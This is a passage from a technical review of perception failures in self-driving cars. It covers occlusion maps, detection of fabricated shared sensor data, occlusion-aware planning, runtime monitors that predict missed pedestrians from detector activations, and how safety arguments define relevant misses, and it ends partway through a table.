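The shadow search still needs some laser points on the object. If a pedestrian's coat absorbs the beams, she leaves a shadow, but step 3 finds no points to explain it, so the method reports nothing. To save time, Hau and colleagues propose a simpler version that would locate obstacles from the shadows alone, which might also detect people like her. But it would have to handle empty patches that have other causes. Some of the phantoms that Shadow-Catcher failed to recognise were in places where the lidar had recorded no road surface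 to begin with.

### Why "unknown" must not mean "free"

On a map with three states (free, occupied and unknown), a lidar shadow belongs to the unknown space. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments*, define the occluded region accordingly. If O is the space that objects occupy and V the space the vehicle can see, the occluded region H is everything on the map that belongs to neither:

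H = (not O) ∩ (not V)

The unknown state also affects how strongly one sensor's failure to report an object counts against another sensor's report. *A Plausibility-based Fault Detection Method for High-level Fusion Perception Systems* (Geissler, Unnervik and Paulitsch, 2020) describes a program that accounts for this with roadside sensors. If sensor A reports an object and sensor B does not, the program checks whether the object is within B's range and viewing angle and whether another object blocks B's line of sight. If B had a clear view, the program counts a miss for B and treats the missing report as evidence against the object. Otherwise, it ignores the missing report.

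The program uses Dempster-Shafer theory, a way of combining evidence that sets aside a separate share for "unknown". Suppose a roadside sensor A reports a pedestrian, and both sensors have a trust value of 0.9. The probability that she exists is the "exists" share plus half of the "unknown" share:

| | Exists | Does not exist | Unknown | Probability that she exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's report alone | 0.855 | 0.045 | 0.100 | 90.5% |
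| B reports nothing, a van blocks its view | 0.855 | 0.045 | 0.100 | 90.5% |
| B reports nothing, its view is clear | 0.371 | 0.586 | 0.043 | 39.3% |

If the program treated B's blocked view as an observation of free space, the van alone would reduce the probability that the pedestrian is there from 90.5 to 39.3 percent. The program would then be close to missing her, even though one sensor had a good view of her.

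Geissler and colleagues tested whether a sensor's number of misses shows that it is faulty. In a simulation of 12 radars along a motorway, they turned one radar by a few degrees, and its share of misses rose because its neighbours still reported vehicles that it should have covered. But when they made the same radar report many phantoms, the neighbours' share of misses rose instead, because they did not confirm the phantoms. So a high miss count can also mean that a different sensor is at fault.

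They averaged these figures over five-second intervals, which works better for detecting lasting faults, such as mud on a lidar, than a single missed pedestrian. If no sensor detects the pedestrian, the program counts no misses.

### Comparing maps between vehicles

Vehicles can also exchange three-state maps, so that one can see what is hidden from another. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception*, built such a system for vehicles that pool their lidar data and run a joint detector on it. Their concern was that one participant might send false data, which could add a phantom or remove a real object. The system also catches ordinary detector errors:

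1. Each vehicle removes the laser points on the road surface, groups the rest into objects and marks their outlines as occupied.
2. It marks a stretch of road as free only if laser points came back from the road surface there and no object point lies in it.
3. It marks everything else as unknown, including everything more than 50 metres away.
4. It sends the map to the other vehicles, along with the movement of each object.
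5. The receiving vehicle moves the objects to where they should be at the time of its own latest scan, then merges the maps. Where one map shows "occupied" and another "free", it raises an alert. It keeps its own observation if it has one and otherwise sets the place to unknown.
6. It compares the merged map with the joint detector's object list. A reported box in free space suggests a phantom, and an occupied area without a box suggests a missed object.

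The last step resembles the phantom and miss tests that a single vehicle can run on its own grid. One difference is that unknown space does not count against a reported object, so this step does not delete a reported car just because it is behind a hedge.

Step 5 shows what goes wrong if a map treats unknown space as free. Suppose a van hides a woman from car A, but car B can see her clearly. If A's map marks the area behind the van as unknown, the merged map uses B's observation and marks it as occupied. If A's map marks the area as free, the two maps conflict, A keeps its own entry, and the woman disappears from the merged map.

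Zhang and colleagues tested the system on simulated traffic with three to five connected vehicles, one of which sent false data. The table shows results for two ways of sharing data. "Errors caught" covers all errors in the scan, whether deliberate or ordinary. "Tampering caught" covers only the place where the false data added or removed an object.

| Shared data | Error | Errors caught | Errors caught with own map only | False alarm rate | Tampering caught |
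|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser points | Phantom | 80.9% | 71.7% | 2.0% | 83.8% |
| Laser points | Missed object | 38.0% | 24.0% | 5.6% | 81.2% |
| Network features | Phantom | 80.1% | 70.4% | 2.0% | 83.4% |
| Network features | Missed object | 42.5% | 28.7% | 2.2% | 83.6% |

The paper gives the false alarm rate as below 3 percent, which is true of every row except the second. Its abstract also gives a detection rate for tampering of 91.5 percent, which is higher than in any row here.

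The system caught about twice as many phantom errors as missed-object errors, yet it caught both kinds of tampering about equally often. Zhang and colleagues explain that most of the misses it failed to catch were ordinary ones beyond the range of the maps. The tampering was always within 30 metres of the receiving vehicle, where the maps covered 95.6 percent of the area. If the system catches ordinary misses within range as often as it catches tampering, the figures are consistent with about half of all misses being within range.

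A coverage figure means little without the area it refers to. The same monitor catches about 40 percent of misses if the count includes distant vehicles and over 80 percent if it includes only nearby tampering. The second figure is more relevant to braking, but it may be too high for ordinary misses, which are often objects with few laser points on them.

The maps from other vehicles helped most with missed objects. They raised the share of misses caught from 24.0 to 38.0 percent in one setting and from 28.7 to 42.5 percent in the other, a relative increase of about half. For phantoms, the increase was only about an eighth. A vehicle can often check a reported object from its own position, but it may not have a good view of an object it missed.

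The results for pedestrians and cyclists need some care, because the text gives the two rates in the wrong order. Read as printed, the system would catch 14.5 percent of phantom pedestrians with a false alarm rate of 78.4 percent. But the next sentence puts the false alarm rate for pedestrians about 12 percentage points above that for vehicles, which was 2.0 percent, and describes the detection rate as stable. That fits only if the rates are the other way round:

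| | Errors caught | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Phantom pedestrian | 78.4% | 14.5% |
| Missed pedestrian | 38.2% | 13.9% |
| Phantom cyclist | 81.7% | 6.5% |
| Missed cyclist | 29.4% | 6.2% |

The false alarms are more frequent because the system measures the area of a conflict, and a pedestrian takes up so little area that small map errors can look like a missed pedestrian.

Timing also matters. When the researchers delayed half of the scans by a tenth of a second, the system caught only 15 percent of misses without correcting for movement and 40 percent with the correction. The whole check took 92 milliseconds on average, slightly less than the time between two scans.

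They also tried the system on recordings from three real cars at a test site in Michigan. In one scene, a car was pulling out of a parking space while another approached from behind, and the false data had removed the approaching car from the joint detector's output. The first car's lidar still recorded points from the approaching car, and the system raised an alarm 2.1 seconds before a possible collision.

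Consistency checks need at least one honest vehicle with a view of the place in question. If no vehicle can see behind a van, for example, every map marks that area "unknown", so the maps don't conflict.

### A child behind a parked car

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The child had run into the road from behind a tall SUV, and the car braked from about 17 miles per hour (27 km/h) to under 6 (10 km/h) before hitting the child, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026). The child suffered minor injuries, and the US road safety regulator opened an investigation.

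According to School Transportation News, in *Investigation into Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continues Following Latest Collision with Student*, Waymo said its system detected the child as soon as they began to emerge. If so, the detector did not miss the child, and a monitor that looks for detector errors would have found none. Only the car's speed before the child appeared could have made a difference.

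A car that brakes at a constant rate a over a distance s slows from v₀ to v₁ according to v₀² − v₁² = 2as. By Waymo's account, its car slowed from about 17 to 6 miles per hour before it hit the child, so 2as is 17² − 6² = 253, in miles per hour squared. With the same braking rate and distance, a car travelling at √253, or about 16 miles per hour, would have stopped in time. This estimate is rough, because it ignores the child's own movement and Waymo's speeds are approximate. Waymo compared the outcome with a model of an attentive human driver, who it said would have hit the child at about 14 miles per hour.

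### Planning for someone who may be there

A vehicle can calculate where its view ends and plan as if someone were just beyond that point. Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer developed an early method of this kind in *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018). It represents a possible hidden road user by a range of positions and speeds, calculates every place they could reach, and checks whether an emergency manoeuvre could still avoid all of those places. Some papers, such as *Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), call these imagined road users phantom vehicles. The planner assumes them deliberately, unlike phantom objects, which are errors in the object list.

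Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova (2026), in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst*, built this into a planner that makes a new plan every 0.2 seconds:

1. Generate many possible speed profiles for the next few seconds.
2. Keep those that avoid all visible road users, assuming that nobody emerges.
3. Of these, keep only the ones from which the vehicle could still brake in time for anyone who might emerge.
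4. Follow the profile with the best combination of speed and comfort.
5. If none is left, carry out the emergency braking that the previous cycle had already checked.

In one simulation, a car approaches the crest of a hill that cuts its view from 50 to 15 metres. Its target speed is 15 metres per second, and it can brake at 5 metres per second squared. At that speed it travels 3 metres before reacting and another 22.5 metres while braking, so it needs 10.5 metres more than its view allows. If a stationary vehicle is just beyond the crest, the car hits it at about 37 kilometres an hour.

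The highest safe speed v follows from the condition that the car must stop within the distance it can see, D. If t is the reaction time and the hidden road user may be approaching at speed u, then:

D = vt + v²/2a + u(t + v/a)

The last term is the distance the other road user covers while the car reacts and brakes. The table uses the values from the simulation and adds an approaching cyclist as a further case.

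| What the planner assumes beyond the crest | Highest speed | Time for 100 m | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15.0 m/s (54 km/h) | 6.7 s | None |
| A stationary vehicle | 11.3 m/s (41 km/h) | 8.9 s | 2.2 s |
| A cyclist approaching at 5 m/s | 7.3 m/s (26 km/h) | 13.8 s | 7.1 s |

The assumption about the hidden road user therefore has a large effect on speed. Nyberg and colleagues limit this effect by assuming that hidden road users obey traffic rules, so their guarantee does not cover someone on the wrong side of the road.

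They compared three versions of the planner. The first ignored hidden road users and could not stop in time. The second also ignored them, but had a safety filter that intervened when a collision became possible. This version braked hard at the crest whether or not anything was there, sped up and reached the filter's limit again. The full planner slowed down earlier and more smoothly, and it also stopped in time when there was a vehicle. *OcclusionCBF* (2026) describes a filter that can be added to any controller.

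The distances are much shorter for a woman behind a parked van. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a programmed driver for such scenes that slows to 4 metres per second before it reaches the van, reacts 0.5 seconds after a pedestrian appears, and brakes at up to 8 metres per second squared. Including the reaction time, the car needs 3 metres to stop from this speed at full braking, and 8.5 metres from 30 kilometres an hour.

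A car that normally drives at 30 kilometres an hour loses about 2 seconds at a single 6-metre van, given the paper's gentle braking before the van and acceleration of 1.5 metres per second squared afterwards. It loses about 9 seconds along a 60-metre row of parked vehicles. Many city streets have such rows on both sides, so the rule would roughly halve the speed on them. Some risk would remain, because the car still could not stop for someone who steps into its path 2 metres ahead.

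### Ways to reduce the delay

The car can sometimes get a better view by moving sideways. Suppose the woman is standing 1 metre beyond the far end of the van and half a metre back from its side. If the car's sensor passes 2 metres from the side of the van, it can first see her 4 metres before the far end, and if it passes at 3 metres, it can first see her 6 metres before.

Earlier observations also help rule out hidden road users. Suppose a lorry hides a strip of road 12 metres long, and the car has been watching both ends for three seconds. A cyclist riding through at a steady 5 metres per second would have come out within 2.4 seconds, so the planner need not allow for one. *Worst-Case Hidden-Vehicle Trajectory Search in Spatiotemporal Occlusion Regions* (2026) applies this idea to vehicles. It keeps a possible hidden vehicle only if some past route, consistent with several earlier frames,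 could have brought it there unseen. The idea probably helps less with pedestrians, who can stand still behind a van and then set off within a second.

A third approach accepts a small risk. Wang and colleagues argue that avoiding every possible hidden road user may be infeasible, since a vehicle might not be able to move until it had seen the whole hidden area. They instead require the probability of staying safe, Ψ, to remain at or above 1 − ε, where the designer chooses the tolerance ε. To estimate Ψ for a given position and speed, they simulate many drives with randomly appearing pedestrians and count those without a collision. The controller may then choose only actions for which:

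rate of change of Ψ ≥ −η · (Ψ − (1 − ε)), with η between 0 and 1

With ε = 0.01 and η = 0.5, for example, a car at Ψ = 0.995 may let the probability fall by at most 0.0025 per second. At Ψ = 0.98, the car is below the limit of 0.99, so it must raise the probability by at least 0.005 per second, typically by slowing down.

The result depends on how often pedestrians appear in the simulation. A rate that suits an ordinary street would be too low outside a school in the morning. *Learning A Unified Risk Map for Autonomous Driving in Partially Observable Environments* (2026) proposes learning the risk from traffic data, as a less cautious alternative to worst-case planning. But people who run out from behind parked cars are rare in such data.

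These planners account for road users who may be hidden, but most rely on the perception system to detect anything in plain view. Nyberg and colleagues explicitly assume that the vehicle correctly detects and tracks everything in its line of sight. Their planner would slow down for a woman who might be behind the van, but it would keep driving towards a woman standing in the open lane if the detector missed her.

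They suggest relaxing this by shrinking the field of view slightly, so that the planner treats its edges as hidden. This could help with people partly visible beside a van, whom detectors miss especially often. For the woman in the open lane, the planner would have to decide which places are empty using a map of observed free space instead of the object list.

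## Predicting misses from the detector's internal signals

The camera and lidar record a woman standing in plain view in the lane even if the detector never reports her. The detector's network processes those readings and may respond to them internally before it discards her. A second model can learn to recognise such responses and raise an alarm. This adds little hardware cost, because the vehicle already has the sensors and runs the network.

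### What the network retains of a missed object

A detection network passes an image through a sequence of layers. Each layer produces feature maps, which are grids of numbers called activations. Each activation shows how strongly the layer responds to a pattern at one place in the image. Only the last layers turn activations into boxes and scores, and the confidence threshold and duplicate removal then delete most of the boxes. Two road images with identical object lists can therefore produce different activations.

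*What's in the Black Box?* (Miller, Moghadam and colleagues, 2022) traces where in their processing two camera detectors miss objects. Faster R-CNN first picks about 1,000 regions that might contain something, then classifies each one. RetinaNet skips the first step and classifies a dense grid of boxes, 163,206 for an image of 640 by 480 pixels. On COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs, Faster R-CNN missed 28.8 percent of 36,335 objects and RetinaNet missed 32.7 percent.

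| How the detector lost the object | Faster R-CNN | RetinaNet |
|---|---|---|
| Had a well-placed box but classed it as background | 58.2% | 77.9% |
| Had a well-placed box but gave it the wrong class | 12.2% | 9.5% |
| Deleted a good box as a duplicate of a worse one | 7.1% | 6.6% |
| Shifted a good box off the object | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| Never had a box on the object | 20.0% | 5.9% |

A box on an object is better evidence that the network responded to it in Faster R-CNN than in RetinaNet. RetinaNet's grid is so dense that some box will fit almost any object, whether or not the network responded to it. Faster R-CNN has to pick out a region first, and it did so for every object that it later classed as background. Miller and colleagues suggest using regions later classed as background as a warning sign, but these would need further filtering because most of the 1,000 regions contain nothing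 of interest.

The drone detector in *SparseVoxelDet* also usually had a candidate box for the drones it missed. In 67.6 percent of its misses, a well-placed box scored below the 0.25 threshold. In another 21.7 percent, the box fitted too badly to count.

### Training a second model on known misses

Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub (2019), in *Did You Miss the Sign?*, built an early monitor of this kind for a traffic sign detector. They trained it as follows:

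1. Run the finished detector on labelled images and note which signs it misses.
2. Take one feature map layer, keep the strongest activation at each place, and outline the areas where it is high.
3. Label an area "failure" if it overlaps a missed sign by at least 0.5, and "imposter" if it does not.
4. Describe each area by its highest activation in each of 4,640 channels, collected from 33 layers.
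5. Train a small classifier to separate failures from imposters.

On the road, the monitor applies the classifier to areas with high activations where the detector has reported nothing. With the alarm threshold set to catch 80 percent of the failures, 90 percent of its alarms were correct on Belgian test images. The monitor did equally well on German signs, although all of its training images were Belgian. Simulated fog reduced the share of correct alarms to 77 percent on the Belgian images and 79 percent on the German ones.

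Lowering the detector's threshold would not have worked as well. The detector missed 25 percent of the Belgian signs in normal weather and about 60 percent in fog. To reduce the fog figure to 25 percent, it would have had to accept every box it produced.

The 80 percent figure applies only to misses that left an area of high activation. A sign that caused no such response never reached the classifier, so the monitor caught a smaller share of all missed signs.

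### Comparing the detector with a general vision model

*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* describes a monitor called KGFP, which looks for missed people. It uses a second network that has learned to represent images in general, in this case a model called DINO, which trained on pictures without labels. For each image, KGFP does the following:

1. Run the detector, YOLOv8, and copy its feature maps at three scales, for small, medium and large objects.
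2. Run DINO on the same image to get 768 numbers that summarise the whole scene.
3. Merge the three scales in a small network that can also draw on the DINO summary.
4. Convert the merged features into a list of 64 numbers, a, and the DINO summary into another, b.
5. Calculate their cosine similarity, s = (a · b) / (|a| |b|), which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated.
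6. Accept the image if s is above 0.843, and otherwise raise an alarm.

The training labels come from comparing YOLOv8's boxes with the labelled people in 64,115 COCO images. An image counts as unsafe if at least one person has no box with a score and an overlap of at least 0.5. Training makes the two lists more similar for safe images and less similar for unsafe ones, and leaves YOLOv8 and DINO unchanged. Two unrelated lists of 64 numbers almost never reach a similarity of 0.843, so the researchers expect unfamiliar images to trigger an alarm by default.

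KGFP's threshold was set so that it would reject 5 percent of the images in which YOLOv8 had found everyone. The test used 2,693 other photographs with 10,777 people. YOLOv8 found 64.3 percent of these people overall, and 84.5 percent of those in the images that KGFP accepted. With a monitor using only the DINO summary, the figure for accepted images was 69.1 percent. With three established methods for spotting unusual images, it was about 65 percent, hardly better than with no monitor, because YOLOv8 also misses people in ordinary pictures.

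Recall rose because the monitor removed many of the images with misses from the count, not because the detector found more people. The miss rate was 35.7 percent in all images and 15.5 percent in the accepted ones, so coverage was at least 1 − 15.5/35.7, or about 57 percent. It would be 78 percent if the accepted images contained half of the people. The researchers do not report what share of images the monitor rejected, which would determine how often a vehicle slowed if it did so at each alarm.

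### Labelling a whole frame as an error

*LFA* (Keser and Knoll, 2026) uses only the detector's own activations. Its monitor takes feature maps from four stages of a camera detector and averages each one over the whole image. A small network learns how much weight to give each stage and outputs "error" or "no error" for the frame.

Keser and Knoll match the detector's boxes with the labelled vehicles and people. They label a frame as an error if any object has no box of the right class with an overlap of at least 0.5. Earlier monitors often learned to predict a frame's average accuracy across classes instead. That average can stay high when the detector finds the only pedestrian and most of the cars but misses one car, even if that car is close.

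They also collect misses from images the detector did not train on. KGFP learned from COCO's training images, which YOLOv8 had also trained on. Detectors usually make fewer mistakes on images they have already seen, so the misses KGFP learned from may not be typical of those in new scenes.

The table compares LFA with a monitor that reads only the last stage. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen error frame gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen error-free frame. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1. BDD100K is a collection of 100,000 driving images.

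| Images | Detector | AUROC, LFA | AUROC, last stage | Error frames without alarm, LFA | Error frames without alarm, last stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | DETR | 0.91 | 0.89 | 21.0% | 6.0% |
| KITTI | Faster R-CNN | 0.84 | 0.79 | 19.9% | 19.9% |
| BDD100K | DETR | 0.80 | 0.77 | 13.2% | 33.3% |
| BDD100K | Faster R-CNN | 0.72 | 0.70 | 3.1% | 4.2% |

LFA has the higher AUROC in every row, but with DETR on KITTI it overlooked more than three times as many error frames as the simpler monitor. The last two columns depend on each monitor's alarm threshold, and the paper does not give the corresponding false alarm rates.

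The published figures for the bottom row set a lower limit on the false alarm rate, F. If R is the share of error frames caught, AUROC must be at least R(1 − F). With an AUROC of 0.716 and R = 0.969, F is at least 26 percent. The monitor overlooks few errors in this row partly because it raises so many alarms.

Keser and Knoll also show two false alarms on KITTI frames in which the detector had found vehicles or a bicycle that the annotators had not labelled. They suggest the monitor had identified gaps in the labels. But the detector found these objects, so the frames contain no evidence of a miss.

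### Following lidar activations over time

TRIM, the lidar monitor that Yatbaz and colleagues built, calculates five statistics for each channel of the detector's feature maps: the mean, the standard deviation, the maximum and the 5th and 95th percentiles. The best version takes them from two early stages of the detector, which gives 1,920 numbers per frame. A small network uses the numbers from four consecutive frames, recorded half a second apart, to estimate the probability that the detector is missing something.

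The maximum is included because it can respond to a small object that barely changes the mean. Suppose a feature map has 20,000 cells and a pedestrian raises the activation in four of them by 5. The mean rises by only 0.001, which would be lost in ordinary variation, but the maximum may rise by 5.

The labels count only misses in the corridor ahead of the car. Of the 22,507 training frames, 3,040 contained such a miss. On the 6,019 test frames, TRIM reached an AUROC of 0.704, compared with 0.686 for the same monitor using a single frame. The detector's confidence scores did worse than guessing, at 0.436. Yatbaz and colleagues think this is because frames with misses tend to be crowded, and a crowded frame is more likely to contain at least one high score.

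The false alarm rate depends on how many of the missed-object frames the monitor has to catch. The counts below are based on the 918 test frames with a miss and the 5,101 without one.

| Error frames caught | False alarm rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23.9% | 459 | 1,219 | 27% |
| 80% | 50.2% | 735 | 2,561 | 22% |
| 90% | 64.2% | 827 | 3,275 | 20% |
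| 95% | 75.9% | 873 | 3,872 | 18% |
| 99% | Over 90% | 909 | Over 4,600 | 16% |

Random alarms would be correct 15 percent of the time. In the 80 percent row, the probability of a miss rises to 22 percent when there is an alarm and falls to 7 percent when there isn't. The alarms are informative, but a car that slowed at every one would slow in more than half of all frames. Yatbaz and colleagues therefore recommend using TRIM to supplement other evidence, not as an alarm on its own.

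The researchers also trained versions of the monitor to predict misses in later frames. AUROC was 0.692 for the current frame, 0.697 for half a second ahead, 0.687 for 1.5 seconds and 0.668 for 2.5 seconds. These versions used all three stages of the network that the researchers tested, so their current-frame AUROC is slightly lower than the best one. The results may not show foresight, because misses tend to persist and a monitor that recognises a current miss will often be right about the next frame as well. The researchers acknowledge this, and they did not test how early the monitor warns of a miss that has not yet begun.

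TRIM is fast. The network that reads the four frames takes 0.16 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, and the statistics take less than a millisecond on a graphics card. KGFP also has to run DINO, and its researchers have not measured the delay. They suggest running the check only once every few frames.

### An alarm without a location

All three monitors discard the missed object's position when they compress their input. LFA averages over the image, TRIM keeps statistics of the whole feature map, and KGFP reduces the scene to 64 numbers. They also learn from labels that apply to the whole frame. Each monitor outputs a single score, so the planner can slow down or hand over control, but it cannot steer around the woman. The score also doesn't show whether she or a parked car 80 metres away caused the alarm, unless the labels excluded distant objects.

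Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues (2024), in *Integrity Monitoring of 3D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems*, trained a monitor to raise an alarm only for misses inside an ellipse around the car, 50 metres long and 20 metres wide. One version of the monitor reads activations from the whole scene and learns the area from the labels alone. The other removes all laser points outside the ellipse and runs a second copy of the network's early layers on the rest.

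| | Errors caught, KITTI | False alarms, KITTI | Errors caught, nuScenes | False alarms, nuScenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole scene, labels limited to the ellipse | 71% | 19% | 62% | 21% |
| Laser points limited to the ellipse | 71% | 36% | 86% | 47% |

An alarm now means that something near the car is probably wrong, which is a better reason to brake. But many of the errors may be harmless, because an object counted as missed even if a reported box overlapped it by as much as 0.7.

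The detector's activations contain information about position, which the traffic sign monitor of Rahman and colleagues uses. The monitor classifies one area of the image at a time, so each alarm points to a place the detector can check again.

*Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) describes a system that uses the car's plan to work out where an unseen object would change what the car should do, then runs a detector on image crops from those places. In one nuScenes scene, the first pass missed a car parked partly in the lane with a person at its open boot, and the plan was to maintain speed. The second pass found the parked car, and the system slowed down. Unlike a frame-level alarm, this method gives the planner an object with a position.

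### Misses unlike those in the training data

A monitor that learns from labelled misses is limited by the accuracy of the labels. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* found that the original COCO labels omitted 13.1 percent of the 4,666 objects in 600 reviewed images. If a photograph contains an unlabelled person whom the detector also misses, KGFP's training data mark the photograph as safe, so the monitor learns not to raise an alarm in the kind of case it is meant to catch.

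The training misses also come from particular scenes. The researchers behind KGFP tested it on six other types of image without changing the threshold:

| Images | People found, no monitor | People found in accepted images |
|---|---|---|
| COCO photographs | 64.3% | 84.5% |
| Rain, snow and fog | 66.1% | 71.4% |
| Paintings | 29.7% | 36.2% |
| Cartoons | 13.2% | 19.3% |
| Average of all six other types | 29.1% | 34.2% |

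The paper's conclusion gives a recall of 85 percent for both familiar and unfamiliar images, but its results support that figure only for the COCO photographs. On cartoons, the monitor accepted images in which the detector had missed four out of five people. This counts against the expectation that unfamiliar images trigger an alarm by default. Weather matters far more than cartoons for driving, and there the monitor reduced the miss rate only from 33.9 to 28.6 percent.

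LFA and TRIM have not been tested in a comparable way. Keser and Knoll trained and tested LFA within each collection of images, and Yatbaz and colleagues tested TRIM on only one detector and one collection.

The kind of miss can also change with the setting. Miller and colleagues found that 83 to 95 percent of the misses on images from tunnel-exploring robots were objects classed as background. When a person turned objects at odd angles in front of a humanoid robot, the main cause of misses was confusion between classes. A monitor trained on one kind of miss may not recognise the other.

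Monitors that do not learn from misses avoid this problem. *Simulation-based Safety Assurance for an AVP System incorporating Learning-Enabled Components* (2023) describes one for a self-parking car. The monitor compares the detector's boxes with estimates of depth and motion, much like the monitor of Liao and colleagues. The detector usually failed to recognise animals, which its training data did not include. The monitor still raised the risk level, and a separate safety component stopped the car.

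### The same sensor and perhaps the same blind spots

The main argument for reading the detector's internal signals is cost. Yatbaz and colleagues point out that extra sensors installed only for monitoring are not always worth their price. A monitor that reads internal signals can also react to a miss that lidar checks fail to catch, such as a low object that a height rule misclassifies as road.

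The objection is that the monitor's input comes entirely from what the detector's sensor recorded, so the activations contain no information about the woman if a van hides her completely or the camera repeats an old frame.

Misses with few sensor readings are a less extreme case. Cao and colleagues searched their nuScenes results for conditions under which only the camera detector finds an object. For pedestrians and traffic cones with fewer than five laser points, this happened in 54 to 67 percent of cases. These objects were clear enough in the camera image, but so few points give a lidar network very little to respond to. A monitor like TRIM would have to find a trace of the object in that network's response.

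KGFP adds a second network, but DINO reads the same image as YOLOv8. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, tested whether separate networks make separate mistakes. They trained pairs of networks to classify small images, such as handwritten characters, and varied the training data, the design and the starting values. Even the most different networks had an error correlation close to 0.60. If each network is wrong with probability p and their errors have correlation ρ, then:

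P(both wrong) = p² + ρ · p(1 − p)

If two networks are each wrong in 1 percent of cases and their errors are independent, both will be wrong in 0.01 percent of cases. If their errors have a correlation of 0.60, both will be wrong in 0.60 percent of cases, or sixty times as often. Gottschalk and colleagues could remove the correlation through training, but the individual networks then became less accurate. Giving the networks different views of three-dimensional digits, to imitate different sensors, reduced the correlation more efficiently but did not remove it.

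These were small classification tasks, far from a street scene, and a monitor can pick up signs that the detector is performing poorly without recognising the pedestrian. The fog results for the traffic sign monitor are closer to driving. Fog more than doubled the detector's miss rate. The monitor, which read the same foggy images, also became less accurate and raised more false alarms, but it still caught 80 percent of the misses that left a trace.

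None of the three 2026 papers compares its monitor with a second sensor on the same misses. That comparison would show how many of the pedestrians a lidar detector misses are also absent from its activations, and how many of those a camera could have found.

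## What a safety argument may assume about missed objects

A developer who puts a driverless car on the road needs a safety argument, a set of claims about the car with evidence for each. The claim about the planner is usually that the car will not cause a crash if the object list is correct. The argument therefore also needs a claim about perception, which has to be weaker than "the list is correct" because every monitor described so far lets some missed objects through.

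### Two statements about the object list

"The list is correct" combines two statements. Let ε be the largest position error the planner can tolerate.

- **No phantoms:** for every reported object, there is a real object within ε of the reported position.
- **No misses:** for every relevant real object, there is a report within ε of its true position.

A monitor can check whether each reported object is a phantom, but it can check for missed objects only where another measurement shows that something is there, such as laser points that don't match any reported object.

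Suppose a woman is 20 metres ahead of the car and a parked van is 35 metres ahead. The detector reports only the van, at 35.3 metres. That report is within 0.3 metres of a real object, so "no phantoms" holds for an ε of half a metre. But it is 15.3 metres from the woman, so "no misses" fails.

A bound on position error doesn't help with missed objects. It limits the distance between an object and its reported position, and a missed object has no reported position. A detector that never reports anything would therefore satisfy the bound.

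*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) requires the perception output to be accurate enough for good driving decisions, except with a small probability δ. Its conditions on measurement accuracy deal with objects that the system reports. Relevant misses and phantoms fall under δ, so a developer has to establish their rate separately.

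The paper also shows that ε needs the right units. A car is driving at 30 metres per second, and a vehicle has stopped 150 metres ahead. If the vehicle is in the car's lane and there is no time to change lanes, the car must start braking at 3 metres per second squared. If the vehicle is 5 metres to the side, the car can drive on. A sideways error of 5 metres is only 3.3 percent of the distance, but here it has nearly the same effect as missing the vehicle. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore measure sideways errors as a fraction of the lane's width.

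### Which missed objects count

"No misses" needs the word "relevant", because no car can report every object in a city. One way to define it comes from responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS), the model of careful driving that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. RSS defines a safe distance to every other road user and prescribes a response, usually braking, when the distance falls below it. For a car following another vehicle, the safe distance is:

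d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B

Here v is the car's speed, ρ its response time, a the most it might accelerate during that time, and b the braking it then applies. The vehicle ahead is moving at speed u and brakes at no more than B. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

A situation is dangerous if the actual distance is smaller than the safe one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use this to define the errors that matter:

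- A **safety-critical miss** occurs when the situation is dangerous and the sensing system treats it as safe.
- A **safety-critical ghost** occurs when the situation is safe and the sensing system treats it as dangerous.

Under these definitions, whether a miss is safety-critical depends on the situation, so missing a cyclist 200 metres away does not count. Weast (2020), in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, goes further and argues that an error should not count as a sensing failure if it leaves the required response unchanged. He gives the example of an object 50 metres off the side of the road, and asks whether a sensor that finds an object in 59 of 60 frames has failed.

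This way of counting seems right, but it builds assumptions about behaviour into the miss rate. For a pedestrian standing on a residential road, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculate a margin of 50 centimetres, assuming that she takes half a second to respond and neither accelerates nor brakes faster than 2 metres per second squared. If she accelerates faster than that, a miss the developer left out of the count may have mattered.

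In *Safe Perception*, Buerkle and colleagues narrow the definition in another way, aiming to detect at least the closest object in each lane within the relevant zone, since only that object can affect the car directly. But the closest object can change quickly. If the vehicle ahead swerves around a broken-down car, the broken-down car becomes the closest object, leaving little time to brake.

With these limits, a more defensible version of "no misses" could read as follows. Every object that

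1. is in or close to the car's path, within the distance the car needs to stop,
2. has been in a sensor's line of sight for the last k frames, and
3. has at least a stated height and width

appears on the object list, within ε of its true position, in at least one of those k frames. The list here means the one that reaches the planner, after the tracker has confirmed its tracks.

Each limit leaves out some objects, and another part of the safety argument has to deal with them:

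| Limit | What it leaves out | What has to cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Zone | Objects farther away | A speed at which the car can stop within the zone |
| Visibility | People behind parked vans | A planner that allows for hidden road users |
| Size | Low or narrow objects, including a person lying on the road | Sensors mounted lower, or a lower speed |
| Consecutive frames | Misses shorter than k frames | A longer response time in the distance formula |

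The last row requires a longer safe distance, which RSS can calculate. The table below gives the safe distance to a stationary vehicle for illustrative values of a = 2 and b = 4 metres per second squared. Allowing five missed frames at ten frames per second raises the response time from 0.5 to 1 second.

| Speed | Safe distance, no missed frames | Safe distance, five missed frames |
|---|---|---|
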